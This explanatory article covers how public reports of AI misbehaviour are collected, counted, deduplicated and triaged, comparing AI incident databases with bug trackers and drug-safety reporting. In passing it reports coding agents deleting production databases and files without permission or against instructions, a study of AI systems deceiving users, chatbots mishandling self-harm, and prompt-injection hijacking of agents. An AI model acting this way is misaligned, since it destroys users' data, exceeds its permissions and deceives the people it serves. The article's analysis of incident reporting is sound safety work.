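# Triage of public reports of AI misbehaviour

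## Who receives reports of AI misbehaviour, and why most of them say little

Triage of public reports of AI misbehaviour means deciding which complaints about AI systems to examine and in what order. The term comes from emergency medicine, where staff sort patients by urgency before treating them. A report is one submission or source document alleging that an AI system misbehaved, such as a web form, an email, a news article or a social media post with a screenshot. Several reports may concern a single event (one occurrence in the world), and many events may stem from a single failure mode (a way a system goes wrong). If a chatbot invents a court ruling for a lawyer in Ohio and another for a lawyer in Delhi, those are two events with the same failure mode.

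Most reports contain little useful information because they repeat a known problem, misdescribe what happened, or include nothing that anyone could check. A few describe failures nobody has seen before, and a company or regulator that finds these reports early can act before more people encounter the failures. These reports arrive through the same channels as the others and look much like them at first glance.

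### Where the reports go

The obvious place to report AI misbehaviour is the company that makes the product. Chatbots generally have a feedback button next to each answer, and most companies have a support inbox. Some also keep public issue trackers for their programming tools, where anyone can post a fault and read other people's reports. Security programmes handle vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker could exploit, and often pay a reward known as a bug bounty.

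Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that some developers give users no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms don't always capture what the harm was. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many companies offer only an email address and that bounties often cover only security. They add that a flaw in one company's model is often present in another's, so a report that reaches only one developer can leave the rest unaware.

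Company engineers want reports of problems they can fix. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's agent, an AI system that acts on a computer or the web on someone's behalf, but OpenAI (2026) accepts such a report only if the attack works at least half the time. Reports of other harmful agent actions must show plausible and material harm. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its own rules, and the announcement gives rude language as an example of a result not worth reporting.

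Companies also have access to the conversations themselves, which outsiders do not. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses language models to search past conversations, where users' settings allow it, for places where the user's mood worsens. Conversations where this happened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the company's published rules for model behaviour. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The macro removed entire rows, and the user came back to say that all the data had gone. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been difficult to detect without that complaint.

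Incident databases, by contrast, serve researchers, journalists and other companies. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026) described in TIME as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a US government workshop, the database's founder, McGregor (2026), recalled why it was named for "incidents". "Accidents" left out deliberate harm, and "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" were "not event-y". So the editors are looking for something that happened, preferably with a date, an injured party and a source they can cite. A flaw that an engineer could easily reproduce but that has not yet hurt anyone fits these criteria badly.

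Regulators mostly want to hear about serious cases, and mostly from companies. Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. In China, AI services must give users a way to report problems and must pass on "illegal content" to the government. The EU's AI Act provides for companies to report "serious incidents" to national regulators. California's SB 53 covers certain safety and security incidents at developers of the most advanced models and creates a hotline for the public.

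A regulator that can fine a company may deter people who know what went wrong from reporting it. Wei and Heim found few reporting systems in other industries that manage both to learn from failures and to punish them. American aviation separates the two jobs by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run the confidential reporting scheme for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. AI companies have the same worry about lawsuits, where the other side's lawyers can use a frank internal account of a harm. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that many companies therefore collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, without calling them incidents or contributing them to a shared record.

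### How many there are

Companies do not generally publish how many complaints they receive. In September 2026 OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, where misalignment means model behaviour at odds with what its makers or users intend. It came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI selected these cases, so their number does not indicate how many complaints it received.

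The databases are more open. McGregor's talk shows that the AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports on 14 May 2026. Its incident numbers then stood a little above 1,470, so there were roughly four reports per incident. The editors added 148 incidents from May to July, or between one and two a day, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). In January, McGregor (2026) wrote in *Funding the AIID* that more than 5,000 reports had been annotated by hand on a tight budget. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger monitor that processes news coverage automatically. The monitor listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in September 2026.

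Social media yields far more material. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs collected 3,391,950 posts from X over five months to find cases where AI systems deceived users or worked against their wishes. A first automatic screen kept 183,420 posts. The Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring project funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute, logged over 300 such incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure (OECD, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, 2026).

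None of these numbers measures how often AI goes wrong. Atherton warns readers of this, explaining that the summer batch contains a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because Atherton searched the local press there. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how much people use the system, which safety researchers call exposure. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars. As more of them take to the roads, the number of crashes can rise even if each mile gets safer.

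### Repeated, misdescribed, uncheckable

The first three reports below are invented. The fourth is real, in paraphrase.

| Report | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Your chatbot cited a court case that does not exist." | Add one to a long tally. It repeats a known failure. |
| "The assistant is spying on me. It knew my town and I never told it." | Find the ordinary cause, perhaps a location estimated from the internet connection. The observation is right and the explanation is wrong. |
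| "An AI agent copied itself to another computer last month. I have since deleted the chat." | Very little. There is no product name, date or transcript to check. |
| A user of the company Replit's coding agent posts on X in July 2025 that it deleted a live database, although the user had told it to change nothing. | Investigate. The user named the product, described the steps and showed the agent's own messages. |

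Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite the Replit case as one that surfaced first on X and forced the company to update its agent. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) recounts a similar complaint from a year later, in July 2026, when several developers said that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission. By then such a complaint was no longer news, and OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand, but the developers had still lost real data. Whether a report counts as a repeat depends on what the recipient has already recorded, and has no bearing on whether the report is true or the damage serious.

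Misdescription is harder to deal with, because the person reporting is often sincere. Shaffer Shane and colleagues worried about posts that presented an ordinary error as deliberate scheming by the AI, so they told the language model that scored the posts to assume a mundane error when in doubt. That rule is sensible if the aim is a count that sceptics will accept, but it also means discarding a new kind of deception if it looks like a mistake.

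The person who saw the failure often lacks the evidence needed to check the report, a point *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes about agents. An agent's written reasoning can help an investigator find the cause of an incident, and the paper recommends that developers and deployers (the businesses that put a model to use) keep such information and provide it on request. In one of its cases, an agent with remote access to a user's computer altered the system until the machine stopped working. A member of the public in that position could report that the computer no longer worked, but little else.

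### The arithmetic of rare reports

Suppose a recipient gets 10,000 reports, of which 20 concern new failures. Reading them all closely would take too long, so the recipient sets up a screener, which might be a junior employee with a checklist or a language model with a prompt. Suppose the screener flags 90% of the reports of new failures (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 95% of the rest (its specificity). Most people would call that a good screener.

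| | New failure | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Rejected | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Of the 517 flagged reports, 18 (3.5%) describe a new failure, and the rest are false alarms. The screener still helps a lot, since the reader now finds one new failure in every 29 reports instead of one in every 500. But it missed two new failures, and nobody plans to read the reports it didn't flag.

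Most flags are false alarms because ordinary reports far outnumber new failures. The screener wrongly flags 5% of the 9,980 ordinary reports, or 499, and correctly flags 90% of the 20 new failures, or 18. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 3.5% to 3.9%, while raising specificity from 95% to 99% would lift it to about 15%. Doubling the number of reports by adding worthless ones, which is easy now that language models can write them, would cut the share from 3.5% to 1.8%. If half the reports in a test sample were new failures, about 95% of the same screener's flags would be correct, so such a test greatly overstates how reliable its flags will be in practice.

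In the X study, a stronger language model scored the 183,420 posts left after the first screen from 0 to 9 for evidence of misbehaviour. Of these, 895, about one in 200, reached the threshold of 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. These incidents are credible by the study's standard, which is a looser test than being new, so 20 in 10,000 is a plausible figure for new failures.

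Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the scoring model behind the 895 incidents on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.70 between the experts and 0.77 between the model and their consensus. That is a respectable result, but 52 posts are too few to reveal a small error rate. If the model wrongly passed one unfounded post in 400, about 450 of the 895 incidents would be false. The trend is more reliable. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, a factor of 4.9, while the posts that passed the first screen increased by a factor of 1.7. At a constant error rate, false alarms would have grown only as fast as the posts.

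### Two older fields with the same problem

Software developers have dealt with public fault reports for decades. Users, testers and other programmers report bugs to the people who maintain the program, usually through a bug tracker, a database in which each fault has its own entry and discussion. Maintainers want to fix the fault, so they need a reproducer, which is a set of steps, code or a transcript that makes it happen again. Once they can reproduce the fault, it hardly matters who reported it or how badly they explained it. People usually report vulnerabilities more privately, so that maintainers can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the weakness. A shared catalogue called CVE gives each publicly known vulnerability a standard number.

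Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines in use for harmful effects. Doctors, pharmacists, drug companies and patients send case reports to a national regulator, each describing one suspected adverse reaction in one patient. In Britain, these reports go through the Yellow Card scheme. Clinical trials are too small to reveal rare reactions, so the regulator looks for them after the drug is on sale. A single case seldom proves that the drug caused the reaction, because the patient was already ill and might have developed the symptoms anyway. Analysts therefore look for a signal, a pattern that suggests a new or changed problem worth investigating. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

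Software and medicine both receive large numbers of reports about products already in use, many from people without training, and both have had time to learn which sorting methods work. AI companies have borrowed bug bounties and issue trackers from software. Shaffer Shane and colleagues look to medicine, and defend their use of unverified posts by pointing out that the Yellow Card scheme cannot confirm every report either.

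The comparison with software is weakest when it comes to reproducing a failure. A program usually fails in the same way when given the same input in the same state, but a chatbot's answers to an identical prompt vary from one attempt to the next. If a failure appears in 2% of attempts, an engineer who tries ten times has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of not seeing it and may close an accurate report. Longpre and Appel therefore ask reporters to state how often the bad output appears, which software maintainers rarely need to know.

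A drug's composition stays the same even though patients differ, so a regulator can add up cases over several years and divide by the number of prescriptions. But AI companies revise their models every few months, sometimes under the same product name, and change the hidden instructions and connected tools in between. A year's complaints about "ChatGPT" therefore cover several different models.

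## Reports, events and failure modes: what is being counted

Five hundred complaints about an AI product may describe 500 unrelated incidents, one incident that 500 people read about, or one fault that harmed 500 customers. These cases call for different responses, so whoever sorts the complaints has to decide whether to count complaints, incidents or faults before removing duplicates.

AI incident databases mostly count events. Bug trackers count failure modes, since programmers want one entry for each thing they have to fix. Pharmacovigilance counts cases, so a side effect that hurts ten people appears ten times. All three fields remove duplicates, but they define "duplicate" differently.

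| | One entry stands for | A second account of the same event | The same failure harms someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An event, or a connected series of events | Another report under the same incident | Usually a variant of the first incident |
| Bug tracker | A defect | A duplicate | A duplicate |
| Pharmacovigilance | One patient's suspected reaction | A duplicate | A new case |

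### How the AI Incident Database files a source

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, distinguish a report, which is evidence, from the event it describes. A report, such as a news article or a court filing, keeps its own title, author and date. An incident ID is a numbered record in which the editors summarise what happened, usually in about 500 characters. The number of reports per incident ranged from 1 to 58 in the March 2025 copy of the database that *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) used.

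The guide has three more categories for material that doesn't fit this pattern. An issue is a hazard or concern with no qualifying event behind it yet. A variant is a distinct event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms as a known incident. Related incidents share something, such as a company, a campaign or a lawsuit, but fail the test for a variant. An editor with a new source goes through these steps:

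1. Search the existing incidents, trying synonyms and the names of the companies involved.
2. If the source mainly adds information about an event already on file, attach it to that incident.
3. If it describes a different event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm, consider a variant.
4. If the people, system, mechanism, setting or harm differ in a way that matters, create a new incident and link it to related ones where useful.
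5. If there is no qualifying event, file the source as an issue or leave it out.

Editors add later developments to the record of the original event. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. A regulator's notice about the obstruction goes into the existing record, and so would a lawsuit or an apology. Editors who can't tell whether two sources describe the same event should keep the report and ask for a review.

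*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced issues and variants. Two years after the database opened, reports that described a risk but no harmful event had piled up in its queue. At least nine of them concerned facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors knew of no Palestinian whom the system had misidentified, so they recorded no incident. McGregor and colleagues recognised that one could call the system's existence a harm to privacy. Filing the reports as issues kept them on record without settling that argument.

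If every misidentification at the checkpoints did come to light, the editors would have too many to write up by hand. Variants let them log each occurrence with much less work. They also help with text and image generators, which can fail thousands of people in much the same way. To make single occurrences citable, McGregor and colleagues proposed an identifier made up of the numbering authority, the incident and the variant, so that AIID:1469.2 would refer to one variant of incident 1469.

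Editors may open a new incident instead of a variant if combining the events would hide differences in actors, places or official responses, or an event's historical significance. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, note that crashes involving the same models of self-driving car have several separate entries. The total number of incidents therefore depends on editors' judgement as well as on how many things went wrong.

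### What bug trackers and drug regulators do with repeats

When a second user reports a known bug, the maintainers close the new report as a duplicate and link it to the original. They lose little by this, because one fix will help both users. The number of duplicates can still help them decide what to fix first, and Bugzilla, a widely used bug tracker, can list the bugs with the most duplicates.

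A drug regulator that closed repeat reports this way would throw away its main evidence. Suppose 30 of its 1,000 cases for a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 5 in 1,000 for other drugs. That sixfold difference is a good reason to investigate. If the regulator kept only one entry for each kind of reaction, liver failure would appear once in the drug's file, like every other reaction, and the difference would be lost.

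Regulators merge reports about the same patient. A doctor and a manufacturer may both report one woman's liver failure, and counting her twice would exaggerate the problem. These duplicates describe the same event, whereas a duplicate report in software can describe a different event caused by the same bug.

AI companies can treat too many reports as duplicates, or too few. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to stop taking prescribed medicine, and the company opens an entry for the problem. If staff close the next thirty complaints as duplicates, they may not notice that 25 of them came in the fortnight after an update, or that most of the users were teenagers. But if the company opened a full case for every court citation the chatbot invented, its staff would spend their time documenting a fault they already know about.

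### One deleted database, counted three ways

Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's customer database. The company reports the fault to the agent's maker, and 40 news articles cover the story. Over the next month, three other users publicly report that the same agent deleted their databases. Assume that the agent was the same version each time and that each user lost data.

| System | Count | The 40 articles | The three later users |
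|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1 incident | Up to 40 reports under that incident | 3 variants |
| Bug tracker | 1 bug | Background, perhaps a link in the discussion | 3 duplicates |
| Pharmacovigilance | 4 cases | Evidence about the first case | 3 new cases |

Counting documents would give 43, or 44 with the company's own complaint. The AI Incident Database would probably hold fewer than 40 articles on the case, because Atherton and McGregor discourage rewrites that add no reporting. Its editors could also, at their discretion, open four incidents. If the three users had complained only to the agent's maker, the database would still show one incident, but with no variants.

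The incident database and the bug tracker both show a count of 1, for different reasons. The database has one main event with three similar ones filed under it. The tracker has one bug because its maintainers believe all four losses have the same cause. If they later find that one deletion came from a faulty permission check, they will split the entry and have two bugs. A single event can also expose several defects. The agent acted without asking, its password allowed it to delete everything, and the company kept its backups in the same place as the data. An engineer could reasonably open an entry for each.

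If 300 later users had lost data instead of three, the pharmacovigilance count would rise to 301, while the other two headline counts would stay at 1. Someone reading only those two counts would not see that about 75 times as many users had lost data.

The example resembles a real event. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the data of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, causing a 30-hour outage. The AI Incident Database lists this as incident 1469, with three reports on the page for *Report 7310* (2026). It lists the Replit deletion of July 2025 as incident 1152, with five reports on its *Replit* page. PocketOS is not a variant of Replit because the two events, though similar, involve different products.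 According to its incident pages, the database groups variants under the first reported incident instead of listing them separately.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues' study of posts on X might have counted the imaginary deletions as anywhere from one to four incidents. The researchers merged groups of posts that concerned the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if the wording was similar enough. This was meant to combine several accounts of one event, but two users who lost their data in the same way could easily write similar posts, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have merged distinct incidents.

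### What published totals count

The choice of unit can change a trend as well as a total. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in American users in 2024 and 2025. They searched the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, then made a separate estimate from usage figures.

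| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Entries about an individual person | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Harms described in all matching entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | about 10 times |
| Individual cases left after removing repeats and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
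| Conversations, estimated from usage | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

The large jump in the third row comes almost entirely from two entries. One is about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other is about an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Each is a single record in the database, which also contains records about one person's death.

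The OECD monitor's 77 entries yielded three cases, partly because of how the monitor groups news articles. It processes them in a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit reported a month after a death may appear as a new incident. Editors of the AI Incident Database would add an article about the lawsuit to the existing record. The monitor also picks up general stories about chatbots and mental health.

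The last row is probably closest to what happened, but it depends on OpenAI's published figures also applying to other companies' chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations on these subjects tripled over the same period, from about 4 million to 12 million. The share that went badly therefore fell, although every count in the table rose.

Researchers who combine databases risk counting an event once for each database that recorded it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analyses 9,705 entries from three collections, 7,027 of them from the OECD monitor, without removing the overlap. An event like the PocketOS deletion, which both the OECD and the AI Incident Database recorded, would appear at least twice. The overlap is acceptable in a study of how organisations respond to failures, but 9,705 is not the number of distinct failures.

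### Campaigns and slow harms

Some harm accumulates from many small events. A disinformation campaign may consist of thousands of AI-written posts, none of which matters much alone. Atherton and McGregor let editors record a campaign as one incident if it is a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. They tell editors not to create a separate incident for every post.

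Part of a campaign can also have its own record if, for example, it has its own date and victim. Paeth and colleagues mention that a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, has a separate entry from the wider Russian campaigns. Both records are useful to someone searching the database, but a researcher who adds them up counts the deepfake twice. A bug tracker would have little to record, since the image generator may have worked as its makers intended.

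Slow harm is even harder to count, because it may not happen at any single moment. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. The database could count the scandal as one incident or count each family separately. In pharmacovigilance, each family would be a case, while a programmer would count one defective algorithm.

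Atherton and McGregor list fallbacks for dating an incident. Editors use the day of the event if they can, then the day harm first occurred, then the earliest known event in a series. If none of these is available, they use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the first public report, and finally the publication date of the main source. This gives every incident a date, but a chart of incidents by month mixes the dates of harms with the dates when journalists noticed them.

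The database's treatment of harm spread thinly across society seems to have changed. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that it indexed such harm as incidents, even when nobody could identify harm to any one person. Under the October 2026 guide, a source that presents only a statistical disparity, with no identifiable events, counts as an issue. Comparing totals from different years therefore requires knowing which rule the editors were using.

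### Shared flaws and changing products

A prompt that gets past one company's safeguards often works on a competitor's model too. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the resulting events can't be variants of each other because the systems differ. Editors can link them as related incidents, but the count won't show whether they reflect one shared problem or several separate ones.

Security researchers have had to decide for years what counts as one flaw. CVE normally gives one number to a flaw in a shared component, however many products contain it. When programmers at different companies independently make the same kind of mistake, each mistake usually gets its own number. AI products have both patterns. Many companies build on the same underlying model, which is much like a shared component. Rival models have no identifiable code in common, but they may fail alike because their makers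 trained them in similar ways.

Drug safety analysts can decide later how broadly to group cases, because they record each one under a particular drug and a standard term for the reaction. They can then regroup the cases by type of drug. For example, muscle damage is a known risk of statins as a group, not just of one cholesterol-lowering drug. AI companies could do something similar by recording the product, the underlying model and the behaviour separately for each complaint.

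When a company replaces the model behind a product but keeps the name, an editor applying the test for a variant has to decide whether the new model still counts as "the same intelligent system". Programmers avoid some of this ambiguity by recording version numbers. If a bug returns after a fix, they call it a regression and investigate again. A company that closes the new complaint as a duplicate of the fixed bug won't learn that its fix has stopped working.

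### One crash, several companies

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has a well-developed way of linking reports of the same crash. Since 2021 it has required certain companies to report crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was active within 30 seconds of impact. Auto Innovators (2021), a trade group for carmakers, complained that one crash could produce four reports, one from the carmaker and one from each of three suppliers. The group calculated that if there were 3,400 crashes a year involving driver assistance, as NHTSA expected, the agency would receive at least 6,800 reports.

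NHTSA eventually reduced duplicate reports by changing who has to file them. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, only one of the companies responsible for a vehicle has to report a crash, unless another has materially different information. NHTSA encourages a company that knows of an earlier report to cite its number. In its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA decided to keep the order as it stands and said it plans to make it a permanent regulation.

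For the reports that still overlap, NHTSA uses several identifiers. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the data fields, explains them:

| Field | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Report ID | One company's report, including later updates |
| Report Version | Each update of that report |
| Same Incident ID | The crash, whichever company reported it |
| Same Vehicle ID | The car, which may have been in other crashes |

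A researcher can count reports, crashes or cars from the same file without NHTSA having to delete anything. If two companies disagree about whether the system was switched on, both accounts remain available. The form NHTSA introduced in 2023 also asked for the system, hardware and software versions, which helps distinguish versions of a product that changes but keeps the same name. However, companies could ask to keep these details confidential.

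This arrangement suits AI complaints better than a simple rule for deleting duplicates. A company could number complaints, events and suspected failure modes separately and link them. The 500 complaints would then stay on file, and staff could correct a wrong grouping by changing a link. This takes extra work, because somebody has to assign the numbers and revise them when new evidence comes in.

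The accuracy of the links depends on the details in the reports. NHTSA warns on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page that it may count a crash twice if it lacks the information to match the reports. A missing or mistyped vehicle identification number can be enough to prevent a match. Complaints about chatbots seldom include a comparable identifier. The closest is the conversation ID, which the company can usually look up but the people running an outside database can't.

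## How duplicates are found, and what each kind of mistake costs

When reports share no identifier, someone has to compare their contents to decide which ones describe the same problem. If a duplicate is missed, one problem is counted more than once. A false merge treats two different problems as one, and the second may then be overlooked. A stricter test for a match reduces false merges but misses more duplicates.

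### Rules and scores

The simplest method is a fixed rule. For a drug regulator with a small database, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (2017) suggests a table of case reports sorted by the patient's age and sex, the drug, the reaction and perhaps the country. The regulator can then look for rows that match.

Fixed rules can miss duplicates when two reports of the same case differ. A doctor may give a patient's age as 64 while the manufacturer, writing after the patient's birthday, gives it as 65. Privacy rules may allow one authority to pass on details that another has to leave out. The second report may also name a different condition because the illness has changed, as when a rash develops into Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction. The agency therefore advises staff to search on broader medical terms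 and to include records where a field is blank. Both steps find more duplicates but also bring in more unrelated cases.

Probabilistic record matching uses a score instead of a rule. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden maintains VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of case reports, and has used vigiMatch there since 2014. According to UMC's *vigiMethods*, vigiMatch compares reports in pairs, raising a pair's score for information that matches and lowering it for information that conflicts. A match on a rare value counts for more than a match on a common one, because two unrelated patients are unlikely to share a rare drug but likely to share a sex. vigiMatch flags pairs that score above a threshold as suspected duplicates. UMC chose the threshold by comparing the scores of confirmed duplicates with those of random pairs.

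### A worked example

Suppose an AI company has 10,000 complaints on file, which form about 50 million possible pairs. If 500 of those pairs are duplicates, a randomly chosen pair has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one.

Statisticians often measure evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds, in this case the odds that two reports are duplicates. Going from 1 in 100,000 to even odds takes about 16.6 bits. Agreement on a detail multiplies the odds by the rate at which true duplicates agree on it, divided by the rate at which unrelated reports do. If duplicates practically always agree, sharing a detail found in 1 report in 1,000 multiplies the odds by 1,000, or about 10 bits, while sharing one found in half of all reports doubles them, which is 1 bit.

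Take two complaints about a coding agent that agree on three details:

| Shared detail | How common it is | Multiplies the odds by | Bits, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual error message | 1 report in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| The date | 1 report in 250 | 250 | 8 |
| The product | 1 report in 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | | 500,000 | 19 |

Starting from 1 to 100,000, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of a match, a probability of 83%.

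The user's operating system provides more evidence. Suppose true duplicates agree on it only 90% of the time, because people sometimes fill in forms carelessly, and unrelated reports agree 20% of the time. If the two complaints list the same system, the odds that they are duplicates rise by a factor of 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2), and the probability rises to 96%. If they list different systems, the odds fall by a factor of 8 (0.8 divided by 0.1), and the probability falls to 38%. If one user left the field empty, the probability stays at 83%.

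Multiplying in this way assumes that the details are independent among unrelated reports, which is often false. The unusual error message appears in 10 of the 10,000 complaints. Suppose all ten came from different customers on the day of a faulty update. Any two reports that share the message then also share the date, so the date adds no evidence. The matcher would still count it, and would give each of the 45 possible pairs an 83% probability of being duplicates. Without the date, the odds would be 50 to 1 against.

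In drug safety, too, reports about different patients can look like duplicates. UMC's *Deduplication through vigiMatch* advises care with reports from mass treatment programmes, such as those for tuberculosis, where many patients take the same drugs. The European Medicines Agency gives the example of newborns who have a reaction at the injection site after a vaccination. Even if the dates, clinic and medical history match, the reports may describe different babies.

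If ten customers complained about the same failure, grouping their complaints into one report would suit an engineer who counts failure modes, but anyone counting affected customers would count one instead of ten.

### How well the scoring works

The best evidence on vigiMatch comes from Tregunno, Fink and colleagues (2014), in *Performance of Probabilistic Method to Detect Duplicate Individual Case Safety Reports*. They ran it on reports that VigiBase received between 2000 and 2010, comparing drugs, reactions, age, sex, country and date of onset. The national centres of Britain, Denmark and Spain then reviewed the suspected duplicates from their own countries and checked which of the confirmed ones their rule-based screening had already caught.

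| | Britain | Denmark | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reports that vigiMatch flagged | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Flagged reports that were confirmed or likely duplicates | 86% | 64% | 33% |
| Confirmed duplicates that the centre had not known about | 60% | 38% | 89% |

The bottom row strongly supports scoring over fixed rules. All three centres routinely screened for duplicates, yet in two of them most of the confirmed duplicates had been missed. The middle row shows how much the quality of the flags can vary between countries using the same method. In Spain, two flags in three were wrong. Most of the wrong flags still linked reports that had some connection, and under 10% in each country linked unrelated reports.

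Across the whole database, vigiMatch flagged 2.5% of the reports with enough information to compare as suspected duplicates. The rate was 11% for cases from the medical literature and 5% for deaths, but only 0.5% for reports from patients and others outside the health professions. Published cases produce more duplicates because several makers of the same generic drug may each report the same article. The rate for patients may be low because fewer people report the same case twice, or because their reports contain too little detail to reach the threshold.

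The national centres reviewed only the reports vigiMatch had flagged, so the study doesn't show how many duplicates vigiMatch missed. Finding them would mean searching pairs of reports with low scores, nearly all of which are unrelated.

The current version is a machine learning model. According to UMC, it also uses dates from anywhere in the report, including the written account of the case, and checks whether one report contains another's reference number. UMC still describes its output as suspected duplicates and warns that it can both flag reports that aren't duplicates and miss ones that are.

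### Confirming a match and merging the cases

In the European Union a person has to confirm every match. The European Medicines Agency runs EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions, where an algorithm first groups reports by country, sex and age and then scores how much they differ. Under the agency's procedure, staff then:

1. Read the full accounts and, if they conflict or say too little, ask the senders for more information.
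2. Treat the cases as separate if they still can't be sure.
3. Record a decision that two cases are not duplicates, so that nobody repeats the work.
4. Check again when new information arrives.

If the cases match, staff combine them into a master case. The originals stay in the database, linked to the master, and can still receive updates, but only the master counts in the search for signals. Merging takes some medical judgement. If one report lists no other medicines and the other lists paracetamol, the master case should normally include the paracetamol. If one says "liver injury" and the other "fulminant hepatitis", staff may keep the more specific term.

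The reporting form has separate fields for duplicates and for cases that are connected but distinct, such as twins or two patients in one article. A later reviewer who suspects that two such cases are duplicates can see from the second field that somebody has already considered the question.

Companies can create duplicates while trying to improve reports. Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* describes how the regulator had to ask drug companies to stop downloading case reports, tidying them up and resubmitting them without new information from the patient or doctor.

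### Bug reports and crashes

A bug report has few structured fields like age and sex, so software researchers have mostly compared the text. The older methods count shared words and give more weight to rare ones, much as vigiMatch gives more weight to a rare drug. They work poorly when people describe the same fault in different words, as when one user writes that "sync is broken" and another that messages sent from a phone never show up on a laptop.

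Dalhousie University's *Double trouble* examined 93,000 reports about the programming tool Eclipse, the browser Firefox and mobile software, and found that standard techniques often missed duplicates that were worded differently. Training a model on reports about the same kind of software helped it find these duplicates, but made it worse at finding those worded alike.

Duplicate crash reports are easier to find because the computer writes them. Microsoft's Windows Error Reporting collects these reports and sorts them into "buckets", using details such as the program, its version and the place in the code where it failed. Other methods compare the call stack, the list of functions the program was in the middle of running. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum et al., 2009) describes the ideal as one bucket for each bug. In practice, a bug that corrupts memory can crash a program in many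 places, which spreads its reports across many buckets. Two unrelated bugs can also share a bucket if both pass bad data to the same function.

A chatbot that gives dangerous advice produces no call stack, because nothing has crashed. An AI agent leaves a log of the commands it ran, which is closer to a call stack. Two reports of agents deleting a database with the same command probably belong in the same group for a first look, even if the causes later turn out to differ.

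Published accuracy figures for text matching deserve some suspicion. In *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (2022), Ting Zhang, Han and colleagues found that the age of the data and the choice of bug tracker both significantly affected the results. They then built a newer benchmark, on which a simple technique beat more sophisticated recent ones for most projects. AI complaints probably become outdated faster than bug reports, because the products and the words people use for them change quickly.

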